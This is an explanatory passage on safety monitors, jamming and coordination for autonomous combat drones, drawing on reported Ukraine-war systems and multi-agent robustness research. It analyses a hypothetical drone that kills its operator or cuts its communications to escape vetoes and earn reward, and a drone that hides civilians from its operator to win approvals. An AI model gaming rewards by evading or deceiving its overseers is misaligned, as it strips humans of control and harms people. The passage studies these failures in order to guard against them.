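The designers of the automatic recovery system ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. In a 1995 study, pilots flew at the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the designers decided that an automatic recovery should begin with less than a second and a half to spare, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted. One pilot said that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false pull-up.

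### A barrier condition

Auto GCAS switches abruptly from the pilot's commands to its own. Another kind of runtime assurance gradually tightens its limits on the agent's commands as the aircraft approaches the edge of the safe region. The rule that sets these limits is called a barrier condition, and a simplified model of an aircraft descending towards a minimum altitude shows how it works.

Let s be the aircraft's height above the minimum in metres, v its rate of descent, and a the greatest upward acceleration it can produce. It needs a height of v² / 2a to stop descending. The safe region can then be written as h ≥ 0, where

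h = 2as − v²

The barrier condition allows a command only if

dh/dt + kh ≥ 0

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and k is a positive constant that the designer chooses. Deep inside the safe region h is large, so it can fall quickly. At the edge h is zero, and the condition no longer allows it to fall at all. If u is the downward acceleration that the agent requests, dh/dt equals −2v(a + u), and the condition becomes

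u ≤ kh / 2v − a

Suppose the aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second, can accelerate upwards at 30 metres per second squared, and k is 1 per second. The limits are:

| Height above the minimum | h | Largest downward acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 37,500 | 95 m/s² |
| 600 m | 13,500 | 15 m/s² |
| 500 m | 7,500 | −5 m/s² |
| 375 m | 0 | −30 m/s² |

At 1,000 metres the limit is beyond anything the aircraft would do, so it doesn't restrict the agent. At 500 metres the aircraft must be slowing its descent, and at 375 metres only a full pull-up meets the limit. If the agent's command would exceed the limit, the monitor substitutes the closest command that meets it. Unlike Lockheed Martin's agent, which could accept an altitude penalty in exchange for a good shot, this agent can't exceed the limit to get one.

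A similar rule can keep aircraft apart. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. Such a rule, set at 500 feet, would have prevented Heron's closest passes. The guarantee holds only as far as the mathematical model matches the real aircraft, so designers add margins for wind, delays and errors.

### Safe manoeuvres that miss the purpose

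Altitude and separation suit this method because a monitor can calculate both from the aircraft's state. A mission's purpose usually can't be defined as a region of states. Suppose an agent has orders to escort a bomber but earns reward for shooting down enemy fighters. An enemy fighter lures it away, and the bomber continues alone. The agent stays above the minimum altitude and well clear of other aircraft, so the monitor doesn't intervene.

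The designers could prevent that chase by adding a rule that the escort must stay within ten kilometres of the bomber. But the agent could obey this rule while flying on the wrong side of the bomber, and it would have to turn back even if it could only save the bomber by meeting the attackers fifteen kilometres out. A human escort who understood the order to protect the bomber would know when to ignore the limit.

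Hobbs and colleagues describe designs with a monitor at every level, including one that checks how the mission planner allocates tasks. Such a monitor could reject a route through a no-fly zone, but it would need a measure of the mission's purpose to reject a safe but useless allocation. The designers would therefore still face the problem of writing the system objective.

A monitor can also act on false information. If a failed navigation system gave the wrong attitude, Auto GCAS might roll a jet upside down and pull it into the ground. The designers added checks for missing signals and for readings outside a reasonable range, and the system will not start a recovery if it detects a fault in equipment it depends on. These checks would not catch forged readings that looked normal, like those from the decoy guns at the river.

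### Agents that fly in groups

AlphaDogfight agents fought one-on-one, but the U.S. Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside crewed fighters. The first prototypes flew in 2025. DARPA also continued the X-62A combat tests in 2024.

Jets that earn reward only for their own hits may crowd onto one target, as the drones did in the worked example, unless the designers use marginal-contribution utility and the jets stay in contact with each other.

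Safety monitors can also conflict. A jet that pulls up to avoid a hill may climb into its wingman, and a group of four aircraft has six pairs to keep apart. One solution is to combine the monitors. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that picks a manoeuvre to avoid both the ground and other aircraft, but integrating the monitors greatly increased cost and development time. Another design keeps the monitors separate and deals with the most urgent danger first, as a human pilot would. This design is easier to check, but an aircraft that avoids the ground may then cross a geofence, a boundary it is supposed to stay inside.

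For a crewed jet, avoiding the ground comes first. If the jet is uncrewed and the geofence follows a neutral country's border, a commander might rather lose the aircraft than let it cross. The order in which the monitors act therefore depends partly on the commander's intent, and someone has to decide it before the flight.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a simulated drone with orders to destroy air defence missiles. A human operator sometimes told it not to attack a missile site, "but it got its points by killing that threat", as DroneXL (2023) quotes him, and so "It killed the operator." In his account, the engineers then trained the drone with a points penalty for killing the operator, and it destroyed the communications tower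 instead.

The story spread quickly, and the Air Force denied it. A spokesperson told The War Zone that it was "a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." The Society published a correction, which Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023) reproduces. Hamilton said he had misspoken, that the idea came from outside the military, and that the Air Force had never run the experiment. He still considered it "a plausible outcome".

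The story is therefore not evidence that any drone has done this, or of how often one might, but it can still support an argument about rewards. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator vetoes three of the attacks. A drone that obeys earns 70 points, while one that silences the operator and attacks every site earns 100. If killing the operator carries a 50-point penalty, that option earns only 50, which is less than obeying. Destroying the tower would still earn 100, because it carries no penalty.

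Even as an argument, the scenario of a drone attacking its operator to end vetoes needs several assumptions. A drone trained by trial and error would have to discover this tactic in training, so the simulation would have to include an operator whom the drone could kill to end the vetoes. The AlphaDogfight agents controlled only an aircraft's flight surfaces and throttle, and their simulator contained no operator to attack.

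The scenario also requires that the drone be allowed to fire when it receives no reply. According to the Society's original summary, which Willison (2023) quotes, the human gave the final "go/no go". Killing the operator or cutting the link reduces the drone's score to zero if the weapon physically cannot fire without a "go", but either action raises the score if silence counts as consent. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes differ in the same way.

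A simpler fix is to give no points for a vetoed target. The drone then earns 70 points with or without the operator, so it gains nothing by attacking the operator or the tower. But each extra approval is now worth 10 points, so a drone that controls what the operator sees could gain points by not reporting the civilians beside a missile site.

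## Drone groups under jamming in Ukraine

In Colonel Hamilton's thought experiment, the drone cut off its own operator. In Ukraine, the enemy cuts operators off by jamming, which means transmitting noise on the frequencies drones use. In June 2025, jamming was still destroying or restricting small drones along much of the front, according to Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*. Some pilots avoid jamming by steering through an optical fibre that unspools behind the drone, but each pilot can then fly only one drone. A group has to rely on radio, cameras or rules that people wrote before take-off.

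### What jamming takes away

The operator's link carries video and reports to the operator and orders to the drones. Without it, a pilot can't steer an ordinary first-person-view (FPV) drone, which is flown by watching its camera feed. A more autonomous group can carry on, but nobody can give it a new target, call off a strike or find out what it has hit. Headquarters may then send a second group against targets that the first has already destroyed.

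Drones in a group use the links between them to share what each one is doing. Losing these links leads to the crowding in the worked example, even if every drone has a sound target list. The links are often harder to jam than the operator's link because the drones fly close together. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of the distance, so a signal from a drone 200 metres away is 2,500 times as strong as one from an equally powerful transmitter 10 kilometres away. A group may therefore lose contact with its operator but keep its internal links, in which case the drones continue to coordinate using orders that may be out of date.

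Jamming can also block satellite navigation, so a drone has to find its position another way. Ukrainian military intelligence, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s V2U drone uses AI for autonomous strikes in Ukraine’s Sumy Oblast*, says Russia's V2U attack drone probably compares its camera images with stored photographs of the terrain. The V2U also carries a downward-facing laser sensor. Analysts at RUSI, a British defence institute, explain in Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine’s best weapons* that a low-flying drone can use such a sensor to match the rise and fall of the ground to a map. Calibre Defence warns that camera navigation can be unreliable where fighting has changed the landscape. In a group, each drone makes its own position errors. If two drones detect the same truck but record positions 300 metres apart, they may count it as two trucks and attack it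 twice.

Designers can reduce the need for constant contact. The trade magazine Uncrewed Systems describes groups in which each aircraft carries either the whole group's flight plan or only its own part, and the aircraft synchronise at checkpoints. An aircraft with the whole plan can take over from a missing partner, provided it detects that the partner is missing.

### When nobody answers

Before the flight, designers choose a drone's lost-link behaviour, which is what it does when its communications fail. Each option protects one part of the commander's intent but compromises another.

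| Behaviour | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The drone, and people near the target | The mission, and the launch site if the enemy follows the drone home |
| Loiter | The operator's chance to decide | Time and battery, so the order may come too late |
| Continue to the last target | The attack | Anyone who has taken the target's place |
| Search within an area | The attack on a target that has moved | Civilians or friendly troops who resemble the target |
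| Self-destruct | The drone's technology, and people near the target | The mission, and people underneath |

If drones are set to return when jammed, the enemy can send them home just by switching on a jammer. Returning also requires navigation, which the same jammer may have disrupted. Public accounts of attack drones in Ukraine rarely mention return or self-destruct settings. Armies have good reason to hide these settings, because an enemy who knew them could trigger a return or self-destruction.

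Other drones continue the attack after losing signal. Kohanets reports in *Russian Molniya Drones Add Machine-Vision Tracking, Boosting Range and Overcoming Signal Loss* that Russia is fitting Molniya drones with cameras that lock on to a target and guide the drone after the signal drops. Continuing the attack is easiest to justify when a pilot chose the target seconds earlier. On a longer flight, the target may have gone, and the threshold from the Golden Horde case applies. Searching can help the drone find a target that has moved, but the drone may instead find one that nobody approved, as with the scattered tanks.

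In a group, drones can also use the lost-link behaviour to predict what a silent partner will do. If every drone returns after two minutes without receiving a signal, the others can treat a partner that has been silent for that long as on its way home, and one of them can take over its target. But jamming is patchy and radios fail in different ways. A drone whose transmitter has failed can still receive, so its timer never starts. It flies on and attacks a target that a partner has already taken over.

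If the timer is too short, drones return home after every brief interruption, but a longer timer leaves them following old orders. Some designs reduce a drone's freedom in steps the longer it is out of contact. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not include a timetable for this.

### The V2U's coloured wings

The V2U carries a warhead of about three kilograms. Its first known combat use was in the Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Ukrainian intelligence reports that it can search for and select targets on its own. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who inspects recovered drones, estimated in May 2025 that Russia was using as many as 30 to 50 a day.

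Early versions of the V2U drone had a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, which let a pilot take over through the local mobile network. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reports that by September 2025 Beskrestnov knew of at least three V2Us without a modem. These drones have no control link for Ukraine to jam, and presumably their own commanders can't recall them.

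Drones without radios can still coordinate by camera. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 article from The Economist in The Straits Times, describes how V2U drones do this. Each drone in a group has wings of a different colour, which sets its place in a queue. A red drone might take the highest-priority target and an orange one the next. If the second drone detects that the first has missed, it takes over the first drone's target. But a drone that loses sight of the one ahead may jump the queue, and the drones behind it follow.

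Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, which entered service more than 20 years ago, follows a simpler rule in a salvo, with the first missile attacking the highest-priority target, the second attacking the next, and so on. This assigns fixed roles, as in the worked example, and has the same weakness when a missile is lost. The V2U's queue can make up for a miss, but each drone then depends on a clear view of another.

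### Three drones and three targets

Nobody has published the V2U's software, so the details below are guesses. A red, an orange and a yellow V2U approach targets A, B and C, worth 10, 6 and 3. Each strike again succeeds with probability 0.8. Red attacks A. Orange watches red's strike, then attacks B if red hit and A if red missed. Yellow watches orange's strike, then attacks the most valuable target still standing.

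Now low cloud hides red from orange while red is still on its way to A. Orange treats red as gone, moves to the front of the queue and dives at A. Yellow can still see orange, so it also moves up a place. Red and orange both attack A. Yellow then attacks B, or A if both missed, and no drone remains for C.

| | Fixed order | Colour queue intact | Orange loses sight of red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of destroying A | 80% | 99% | 99% |
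| Chance of destroying B | 80% | 90% | 77% |
| Chance of destroying C | 80% | 51% | 0% |
| Expected value | 15.2 | 16.8 | 14.5 |

The intact queue beats the fixed order because later drones make up for earlier misses. The broken queue does worse than either. It destroys A as often as the intact queue does, because A can still receive up to three strikes, so an officer who checked only the top target would find nothing wrong. The whole loss comes from B and C. The expected value drops by about 14%, but if C is the radar that must be destroyed before the brigade can cross, the mission fails every time.

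Yellow correctly kept its place behind orange, but orange was in the wrong place, so yellow was too. In a queue of six, the same mistake by the second drone would put the four drones behind it in the wrong place. If the cloud also hid orange from yellow, and yellow assumed it was first, all three drones would attack A and the expected value would fall to 9.9.

Still, jumping the queue is a reasonable rule. If the enemy had shot red down, moving up would have been the right response:

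| | Red is still flying | Red is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Orange moves up to A | 14.5 | 13.4 |
| Orange keeps its place and attacks B | 15.7 | 7.7 |

With these values, orange should move up if there is more than a one in six chance that red is lost. But a drone that can't detect red can't directly tell whether red has crashed or is hidden by a cloud, so it will sometimes move up unnecessarily. If both drones had radios, a short signal from red would show that it was still flying.

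### The attack at Velykyi Burluk

On 24 May 2025 Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk in the Kharkiv region and then dived. He thought they had picked out a cluster of vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market. The OECD entry *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) classes the market attack as an AI incident that injured people, but it draws on press reports, so it adds no independent evidence.

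Too little is known to tell whether the drones departed from what their commander wanted. Early V2Us allowed manual control, so a pilot may have chosen the targets. If the drones chose them, Long War Journal suggests two explanations. The software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or its developers may have set it to attack civilian vehicles because soldiers on both sides use them. The first would be a case of missing information. The second would be a specification gap only if the commander didn't want such attacks, which nobody outside the Russian forces knows.

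The target list stored on the drones would help to answer this. According to Euromaidan Press, V2Us scan for matches to stored images of tanks, rocket launchers, artillery and air defences. If the list contained only those, the drones probably misidentified the vehicles at the market. But Calibre Defence found it unclear what the developers had trained the drones to attack.

### Pasika and Swarmer

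Sine Engineering, a company in Lviv, leaves the choice of target to a person. Its Pasika system lets FPV drones navigate on their own to a preset area and circle there, in radio contact with each other, until the operator orders them to strike targets he or she has identified. A National Guard operator with the call sign Samosud told The Economist that Pasika had been highly effective against massed Russian assaults, which might have moved too fast for pilots sending drones one at a time.

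Pasika needs a working link just when the enemy has most reason to jam it. If, for example, the batteries allow ten minutes of circling and the jamming lasts fifteen, the drones have to do something else before an order can arrive. Public descriptions of Pasika leave it unclear what that is. In Commercial UAV News' *Sine Engineering*, the company emphasises resilient data links and navigation without GPS. Stronger links make the problem rarer, but the drones still need a rule for what to do when a link fails.

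The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (6 November 2026) describes a similar method for cargo drones, without naming the maker. The operator marks an area on a map, the software plans routes that avoid collisions, and the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its deliveries within a month, although the ministry gives no starting figure and reports no failures. The ministry calls the drones invulnerable to electronic warfare because they fly without GPS. But it also credits "secure communications" with keeping them on course, so they may still depend on a link that an enemy can attack.

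Swarmer, a company with offices in Austin, Kyiv and Warsaw, leaves more decisions to its software. Its first reported success, in September 2025, used one scout and two bombers under a single operator. The operator finds a target with the scout, and the bombers attack it automatically. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones*, which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, adds that the operator may be able to transmit only once a minute. The bombers time their attacks by their distance, battery charge and munitions, and continue until the target appears destroyed.

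Two bombers with a single target and a shared aim have no reason to compete. Brief contact also gives the enemy less to jam. However, an order to stop can arrive a minute late, and in that time a truck at 60 kilometres an hour covers a kilometre. The stopping rule could also lead the bombers to use up every munition on a bunker that looks intact after a direct hit, or to stop attacking an undamaged gun because smoke makes it look destroyed.

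The American company Auterion sells swarming software called Nemyx. Lorenz Meier, who heads the company, says that when the group loses one drone, another automatically takes over its target. Jamming can cause the same error here as in the V2U's queue, because a drone whose radio is jammed may still be on its way to attack.

### Claims and wrecks

The best physical evidence about any of these systems comes from V2Us that Ukraine has recovered. A wreck can show that a drone had a camera, a laser sensor or no modem, but not how seven drones divided up their targets, at least until someone extracts the software and publishes what it does. Ukrainian intelligence did not address whether V2Us cooperate, and Long War Journal infers from Beskrestnov's accounts that they do. When a reconnaissance version appeared in August 2025, Beskrestnov, who studies the wrecks, said in Ukrainska Pravda's *New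 AI-powered reconnaissance drone spotted on battlefield* (2025) that the most important question for him was how it interacted with the attack version.

The queue-jumping failure is less well supported. It appears in one magazine article, which gives no date, place or number of cases. The mechanism is plausible, and it follows almost directly from a rule that uses another drone's position as a signal, but nobody has published an example from combat.

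Manufacturers' figures are larger but harder to use. Swarmer told investors that its platform had gathered data from more than 100,000 combat missions, according to RazomUA's *Swarmer heads to Nasdaq*. It is unclear from that total how many missions involved drones coordinating with one another, or how many went wrong. A Ukrainian officer whose unit has used the software more than 100 times has more direct experience, but as a satisfied customer he may not be impartial. The Russian state company Rostec claims that one operator could direct up to ten attack drones, which would strike together after the operator confirms the target. Nobody has independently verified this claim, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Develops Coordinated Drone Swarm System Based on Supercam UAVs*.

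The two armies also disagree about whether Russia has already used drone swarms, and each has an interest in its own account. In July 2026, TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* reported a claim in the Russian Defence Ministry's journal that groups of 20 to 30 long-range Geran drones shared out roles as scouts, decoys and attackers, and overloaded Ukrainian air defences by 300–400%. It is not clear what that percentage measures. Colonel Pavlenko, who heads Ukraine's electronic warfare forces, told the defence publisher Janes that drones Russia launches together arrive at different times after flying 200 kilometres, which gives the defenders time to react. He distinguishes such combined attacks from true swarms.

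Outside analysts have been more cautious than the makers. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* gave a sceptical assessment of both sides' AI drones. The Economist's 2026 article still reported that some Ukrainian analysts expected mature swarms of tens of drones to take another two or three years, largely because radio networks between many drones are hard to scale up.

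Secrecy is only part of the reason so little is reported about failures. Jamming cuts off a drone's data as well as its control, so when one disappears, its own side often can't tell whether it crashed, ran out of power, was shot down or attacked the wrong target. Unlike the Golden Horde engineers, a unit at the front usually knows only that the drone is missing.

### A Swedish test and the limits of an area

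In September 2026 several outlets reported that a drone with NATO backing had picked its own target and struck it. The flight had taken place in January, at a demonstration by the weapons maker BAE Systems Bofors. The software came from the Swedish company Scaleout, which had received €100,000 from NATO's technology accelerator. According to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, the drone searched for about 200 seconds, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle highest, flew to it and dropped an explosive, all in under 320 seconds.

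The drone did not need its communications link, but the link stayed up throughout and a pilot was on standby, so the flight did not test the drone under jamming. In a later demonstration for the Swedish Air Force, in June, Scaleout deliberately cut the link to a computer on the ground, not to a drone. The computer kept detecting objects while offline and sent its records when the link came back.

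It is also unclear how firm the drone's area limit was. The headline of Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) mentions a human-drawn map, but the text refers only to parameters that people had set. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), the company's account of an Arctic demonstration of the software, doesn't describe a geographic boundary.

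A geographic limit would restrict where a drone may strike, but what it attacks inside the area would still depend on how well it recognises targets. Suppose an area contains 4 army trucks and 36 civilian vans, and the software correctly flags 90% of the trucks but also flags 5% of the vans. On average it flags 3.6 trucks and 1.8 vans, so a third of the vehicles it would attack are civilian. Halving the area, with the same mix of traffic, would halve both numbers and put fewer civilians in danger, but a third of the vehicles attacked would still be civilian.

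Where planners draw the area therefore matters more than its size. An area around a trench line may contain no civilians, but a boundary around a busy road can't separate civilian vehicles from military ones. RFE/RL reports that Ukrainian drones, including the American-made Hornet, have destroyed trucks on roads that civilian and military vehicles share. Russian crews have painted vehicles in dazzling patterns, which may confuse software trained on pictures of ordinary green trucks. Civilians can also enter an area after planners draw it, so the limit needs an expiry time.

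Jamming makes the boundary less reliable, because the drone needs an accurate position to stay inside it. If planners allow for a position error of 500 metres, they have to shrink a square five kilometres wide to four, and give up 9 of its 25 square kilometres. Without that margin, the drone could strike half a kilometre outside the area while recording its position as inside. A drone can also leave the area while pursuing a target. Scaleout's software sends the drone to a target's last known position and keeps it searching, so a designer who added a boundary would have to make the boundary override the pursuit.

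Restricting several drones to a permitted area would not make them divide up their targets. Scaleout's software scores each object it detects and can switch to a better target during the flight without asking the operator. The company tested it on one aircraft and says coordinating several is the next step. If three such drones were out of contact and a high-scoring launcher drove into view, all three might abandon their targets and attack it without leaving the permitted area.

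## Attacks on one member of a cooperating team

An enemy may do more damage by corrupting a single drone and leaving its radio working than by jamming it. The other drones can detect that a jammed drone has gone silent, but they keep relying on a corrupted one that still transmits.

At the river, the enemy could interfere with the drones in three ways. It could place inflatable guns on the northern bank, so that the northern drone's reports would match what it observed but be wrong. It could forge radio traffic, so that when the northern drone reports that its target gun is still firing, the southern drone receives a message that the gun is destroyed. Or it could take over the northern drone, which would then spare its target while replying to the other drones as usual.

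A Byzantine agent is a group member that may send false or inconsistent information because it is faulty or has been captured. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) stresses that such an agent continues to act and appears to be working.

A defence against one kind of attack may be useless against another. Encryption can protect messages, but it doesn't prevent an inflatable decoy gun from fooling a camera or a captured drone from sending correctly encrypted false reports.

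### Why training together exposes a team

Designers usually train cooperating agents in a simulator, where the training procedure has access to everything in the simulation, and then have each agent act only on its own observations. In QMIX, a widely used example, each agent has a network that estimates the value of every available action. Another network combines these estimates into one for the whole team, and training raises the team's shared reward.

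Each agent learns to fit its behaviour to what the others do. If one drone always covers the left side in training, its partner can ignore that side without losing reward, so training doesn't teach it to check there. When the first drone stops covering the left, the partner faces a situation it has never practised.

In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) suggested that the cooperation that makes such teams strong also makes them more vulnerable to the failure of one member. They pointed out that the combined estimate assumes every agent takes its best action, so it becomes inaccurate once one doesn't.

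### One deceived unit in StarCraft

Lin and colleagues tested this in StarCraft II, a strategy game whose small battles are a standard research benchmark. Their team of five agents, two Stalkers and three Zealots, fought an identical team controlled by the computer and normally won 98.9% of battles.

The researchers altered only what one Stalker observed. Its observation consisted of 96 numbers between −1 and 1, and the changes to them added up to 8.3 on average. The team's win rate fell to 0%, and its average reward fell from 20 to 9.4. The deceived Stalker typically walked away from its team, hid until the others were nearly beaten, and then approached the enemy.

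The deception itself had less effect than the win rate's fall to zero suggests. When the researchers made the Stalker act at random, the team won only 3.4% of its battles. When the two sides are equal, losing the use of one unit in five may be enough to cause defeat.

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a team of ten trained marines beat eleven computer-controlled ones almost every time. But a team of eleven mostly lost when a hostile policy controlled one of its members, the "traitor". That team would have done better without the traitor, so a drone group might gain a lot from being able to identify and ignore a corrupted partner.

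### Altered messages and hijacked actions

In more recent attacks, the attacker chooses which agent to target and when. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, altered the messages reaching one agent at a time. Two of the three researchers work at DST Group, Australia's defence science organisation. In their largest task, up to 20 vehicles passed through four intersections. Each could only stop or go, and relied on the others' messages about what lay beyond its own limited range.

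Without an attack, the team averaged 0.14 collisions per run. The researchers' strongest attack raised this to 18 when it altered messages in about half of the time steps. An older method of choosing when to attack raised it to 22 when it altered messages in three-quarters of the steps.

The attacks did much less harm to teams that used a small learned vocabulary. Their agents chose from four messages instead of sending everything they observed, and the worst attack raised collisions from 0.16 to 0.67. The attacks seldom changed what these agents did, perhaps because the agents depended less on messages. But a small vocabulary can reduce performance when there is no attack. In a navigation task with three agents, the team with the small vocabulary scored 0.68, while the team that shared full observations scored 1.56.

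Some attacks on the navigation teams improved the score, which should be impossible if every agent is already choosing its best action. Standen and colleagues take this as evidence that the teams were less well trained than they had assumed.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent result on teammates under hostile control. The attacker overrides the action of one StarCraft unit for a single time step. For the next three steps, it overrides the actions of the units most likely to respond. The attack thus exploits the team's tendency to help a member in trouble.

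Across six maps, with teams of three to ten units, this attack cut the average win rate from 98.7% to 39.4%. Interference with random units at random moments cut it only to 78.6%. On a map with eight marines on each side, one attack lasting four time steps reduced the win rate from 97.6% to 11.4%. The attacker starts with one unit but controls several by the end, so these results don't show what one compromised unit can do alone.

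A captured drone may also act normally and send false reports. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) describes a simulation in which four defenders directed by language models protected an area against two or four intruders. When one defender falsified an intruder's position, intruders got through more often, by 12 percentage points if a central commander assigned the tasks and by 5 if the defenders used an auction. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero, so the increases may be due to chance. The choice of language model mattered more. With false reports, intruders breached the area in 22 of 60 runs under a low-cost commander model and in 4 of 60 under a stronger one.

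In the StarCraft and traffic experiments, the attackers knew the networks they attacked in detail. An enemy in the field would usually know less, but it might know almost as much if it had recovered a drone carrying the same software as the rest of the fleet.

### Discarding extreme reports

One defence limits how far any single report can move the group. Suppose five drones at the river must agree on a time for a simultaneous strike. Each starts with its own proposal, in minutes after four o'clock, and repeatedly replaces it with the average of its own value and those it receives. In a connected group with no compromised drones, the values settle on a common time. Researchers call this process consensus.

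A drone that holds 10 receives 9, 10, 11 and 50, and the 50 comes from a captured drone. Plain averaging gives

(10 + 9 + 10 + 11 + 50) / 5 = 18

If the captured drone keeps repeating 50, further rounds pull the whole group towards 50. One corrupted member can then dictate the result.

In resilient consensus, each drone discards extreme reports before it averages. The best-known version, W-MSR, has a setting F, the number of corrupted neighbours it should withstand. Each drone removes up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below its own. With F = 1, the drone at 10 removes 50 and 9, and the average becomes

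(10 + 10 + 11) / 3 ≈ 10.3

An honest drone doesn't need to work out which neighbour is corrupted. A corrupted drone that reports 11 may get past the filter, but it can't pull the group further than an honest drone could. As long as no drone has more than F corrupted neighbours, the honest drones' values stay within the range of their starting values.

The designer has to choose F before knowing how many drones the enemy will capture. If two captured drones both report 50 and the honest reports are 9 and 10, the same filter removes the 9 and only one 50, and the average is then 23.3.

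The filter also discards accurate reports that look extreme. Suppose the 50 came from an uncompromised drone, the only one to detect that the brigade was running 40 minutes late. The others would ignore it and strike too early. Mission command relies on subordinates who know something headquarters doesn't, but resilient consensus gives an extreme report from such a subordinate no more weight than one from a captured drone.

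If the drones filter each coordinate of a position separately, they can still get the location wrong. Suppose honest estimates of a truck's position all lie along a road running from south-west to north-east. The filtered east and north coordinates each stay within the honest range, but the combined point may be in a village south-east of the road. *Resilient Multi-Dimensional Consensus in Adversarial Environment* (2020) describes work on tighter methods that keep the result within the shape formed by the honest estimates.

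### The links that resilient consensus needs

Discarding reports can prevent agreement even when every drone is honest. Suppose six honest drones form two clusters of three, and each drone is linked to the other two in its cluster and to one drone in the other cluster. The first cluster proposes 10 and the second proposes 20. With F = 1, every drone discards its only report from the other cluster as extreme, so the two clusters never agree.

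The group therefore needs enough links between any two of its parts. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of drones, at least one group contains a drone with r or more neighbours outside its own group. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) gives (2F + 1)-robustness as sufficient for agreement when the whole group contains F Byzantine drones. This is enough because, of 2F + 1 outside reports, F may be false and the filter may discard another F, which leaves at least one honest report to shift the drone's value. A weaker condition is enough if a captured drone has to send everyone the same value, as it would over a shared broadcast.

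To withstand one Byzantine drone, the network must be 3-robust, which takes at least five drones. Five drones have ten possible links. By the definition above, they can lose any one of them and stay 3-robust, but the loss of any second link breaks the condition. If jamming blocks each link independently with probability p, the chance that the condition holds is

(1 − p)^10 + 10p(1 − p)^9

That is 74% when p is 0.1 and 38% when p is 0.2. These figures are only a rough guide, because real jamming tends to block neighbouring links together. *Probabilistically Resilient Multi-Robot Informative Path Planning* (2022) uses this kind of probability to choose routes that make robots more likely to keep the links they need. *Resilient Average Consensus* (2022) warns more generally that such network conditions may be hard to satisfy in practice.

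When jamming removes too many links, the drones are no longer guaranteed to agree on a strike time, but they are still protected against extreme reports. They may strike at different times, though still within the range set by the honest drones. The designer could have the drones lower F as links disappear. At F = 0 the method becomes plain averaging, which needs only a connected network to reach agreement, but the captured drone can then dictate the strike time again.

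*Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (Yuan and Ishii, 2022) shows that drones need fewer direct links if they can relay values through several others. The method has to allow for relayed values arriving at different times.

Ullah and colleagues tested the effect of lost links on defenders that coordinated by auction rather than by trimmed averaging. With a perfect network, no two defenders committed to the same task. When the researchers limited radio range, duplicate commitments appeared in 27% of checks. But the breach rate did not rise, possibly because a defender that was cut off could still act on its own bids.

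### Byzantine generals and signed orders

Averaging suits quantities such as times and positions. If the drones must decide whether to attack or withdraw, they must all reach the same answer, and a compromise is useless. Lamport, Shostak and Pease analysed this problem in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), where generals around a city must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. They showed that, with ordinary messages, agreement is possible only if fewer than a third of the generals are traitors.

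A team of three drones cannot be sure of acting together if one of them has been captured. Suppose a captured lead drone orders the northern drone to attack and the southern drone to withdraw, and the two then tell each other their orders. The northern drone has an order to attack and a report from the southern drone that the order was to withdraw. It would have received the same messages if the lead had ordered both to attack and the southern drone were the captured one. In that case it should obey the lead. Because it cannot distinguish the two cases, it attacks in both. By the same reasoning, the southern drone obeys its own order and withdraws, so the northern drone attacks alone.

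A fourth drone solves the problem. Each of the three followers compares the order it received with the orders the other two say they received, and follows the majority. If the lead is captured and sends two orders to attack and one to withdraw, all three followers have the same three orders to compare, so they all attack. If a follower is captured instead, the other two still have a majority for the lead's real order.

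A group therefore needs 4 drones to withstand one traitor, 7 for two and 10 for three. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) adds that the number of traitors, or Byzantine agents, must be less than half the network's connectivity, which is the smallest number of members whose removal would split it. With one traitor, the connectivity must be at least three, so a jammer that leaves any drone with only two links breaks this condition, however large the group is.

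Lamport and his colleagues showed that if messages carry signatures nobody can forge, the one-third limit disappears and the loyal members can agree however many traitors there are. If the lead drone signs its orders, the southern drone cannot invent an order to withdraw. If the lead signs two conflicting orders, its followers can compare them, recognise that the lead is corrupted and follow a rule they agreed beforehand, such as withdrawing.

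This result assumes that messages between loyal members arrive and that a drone can detect when a message is missing, which jamming may prevent. A signature also proves only who sent a message, and a captured drone can use its own key to sign a false report of where the guns are.

### Practising against attack

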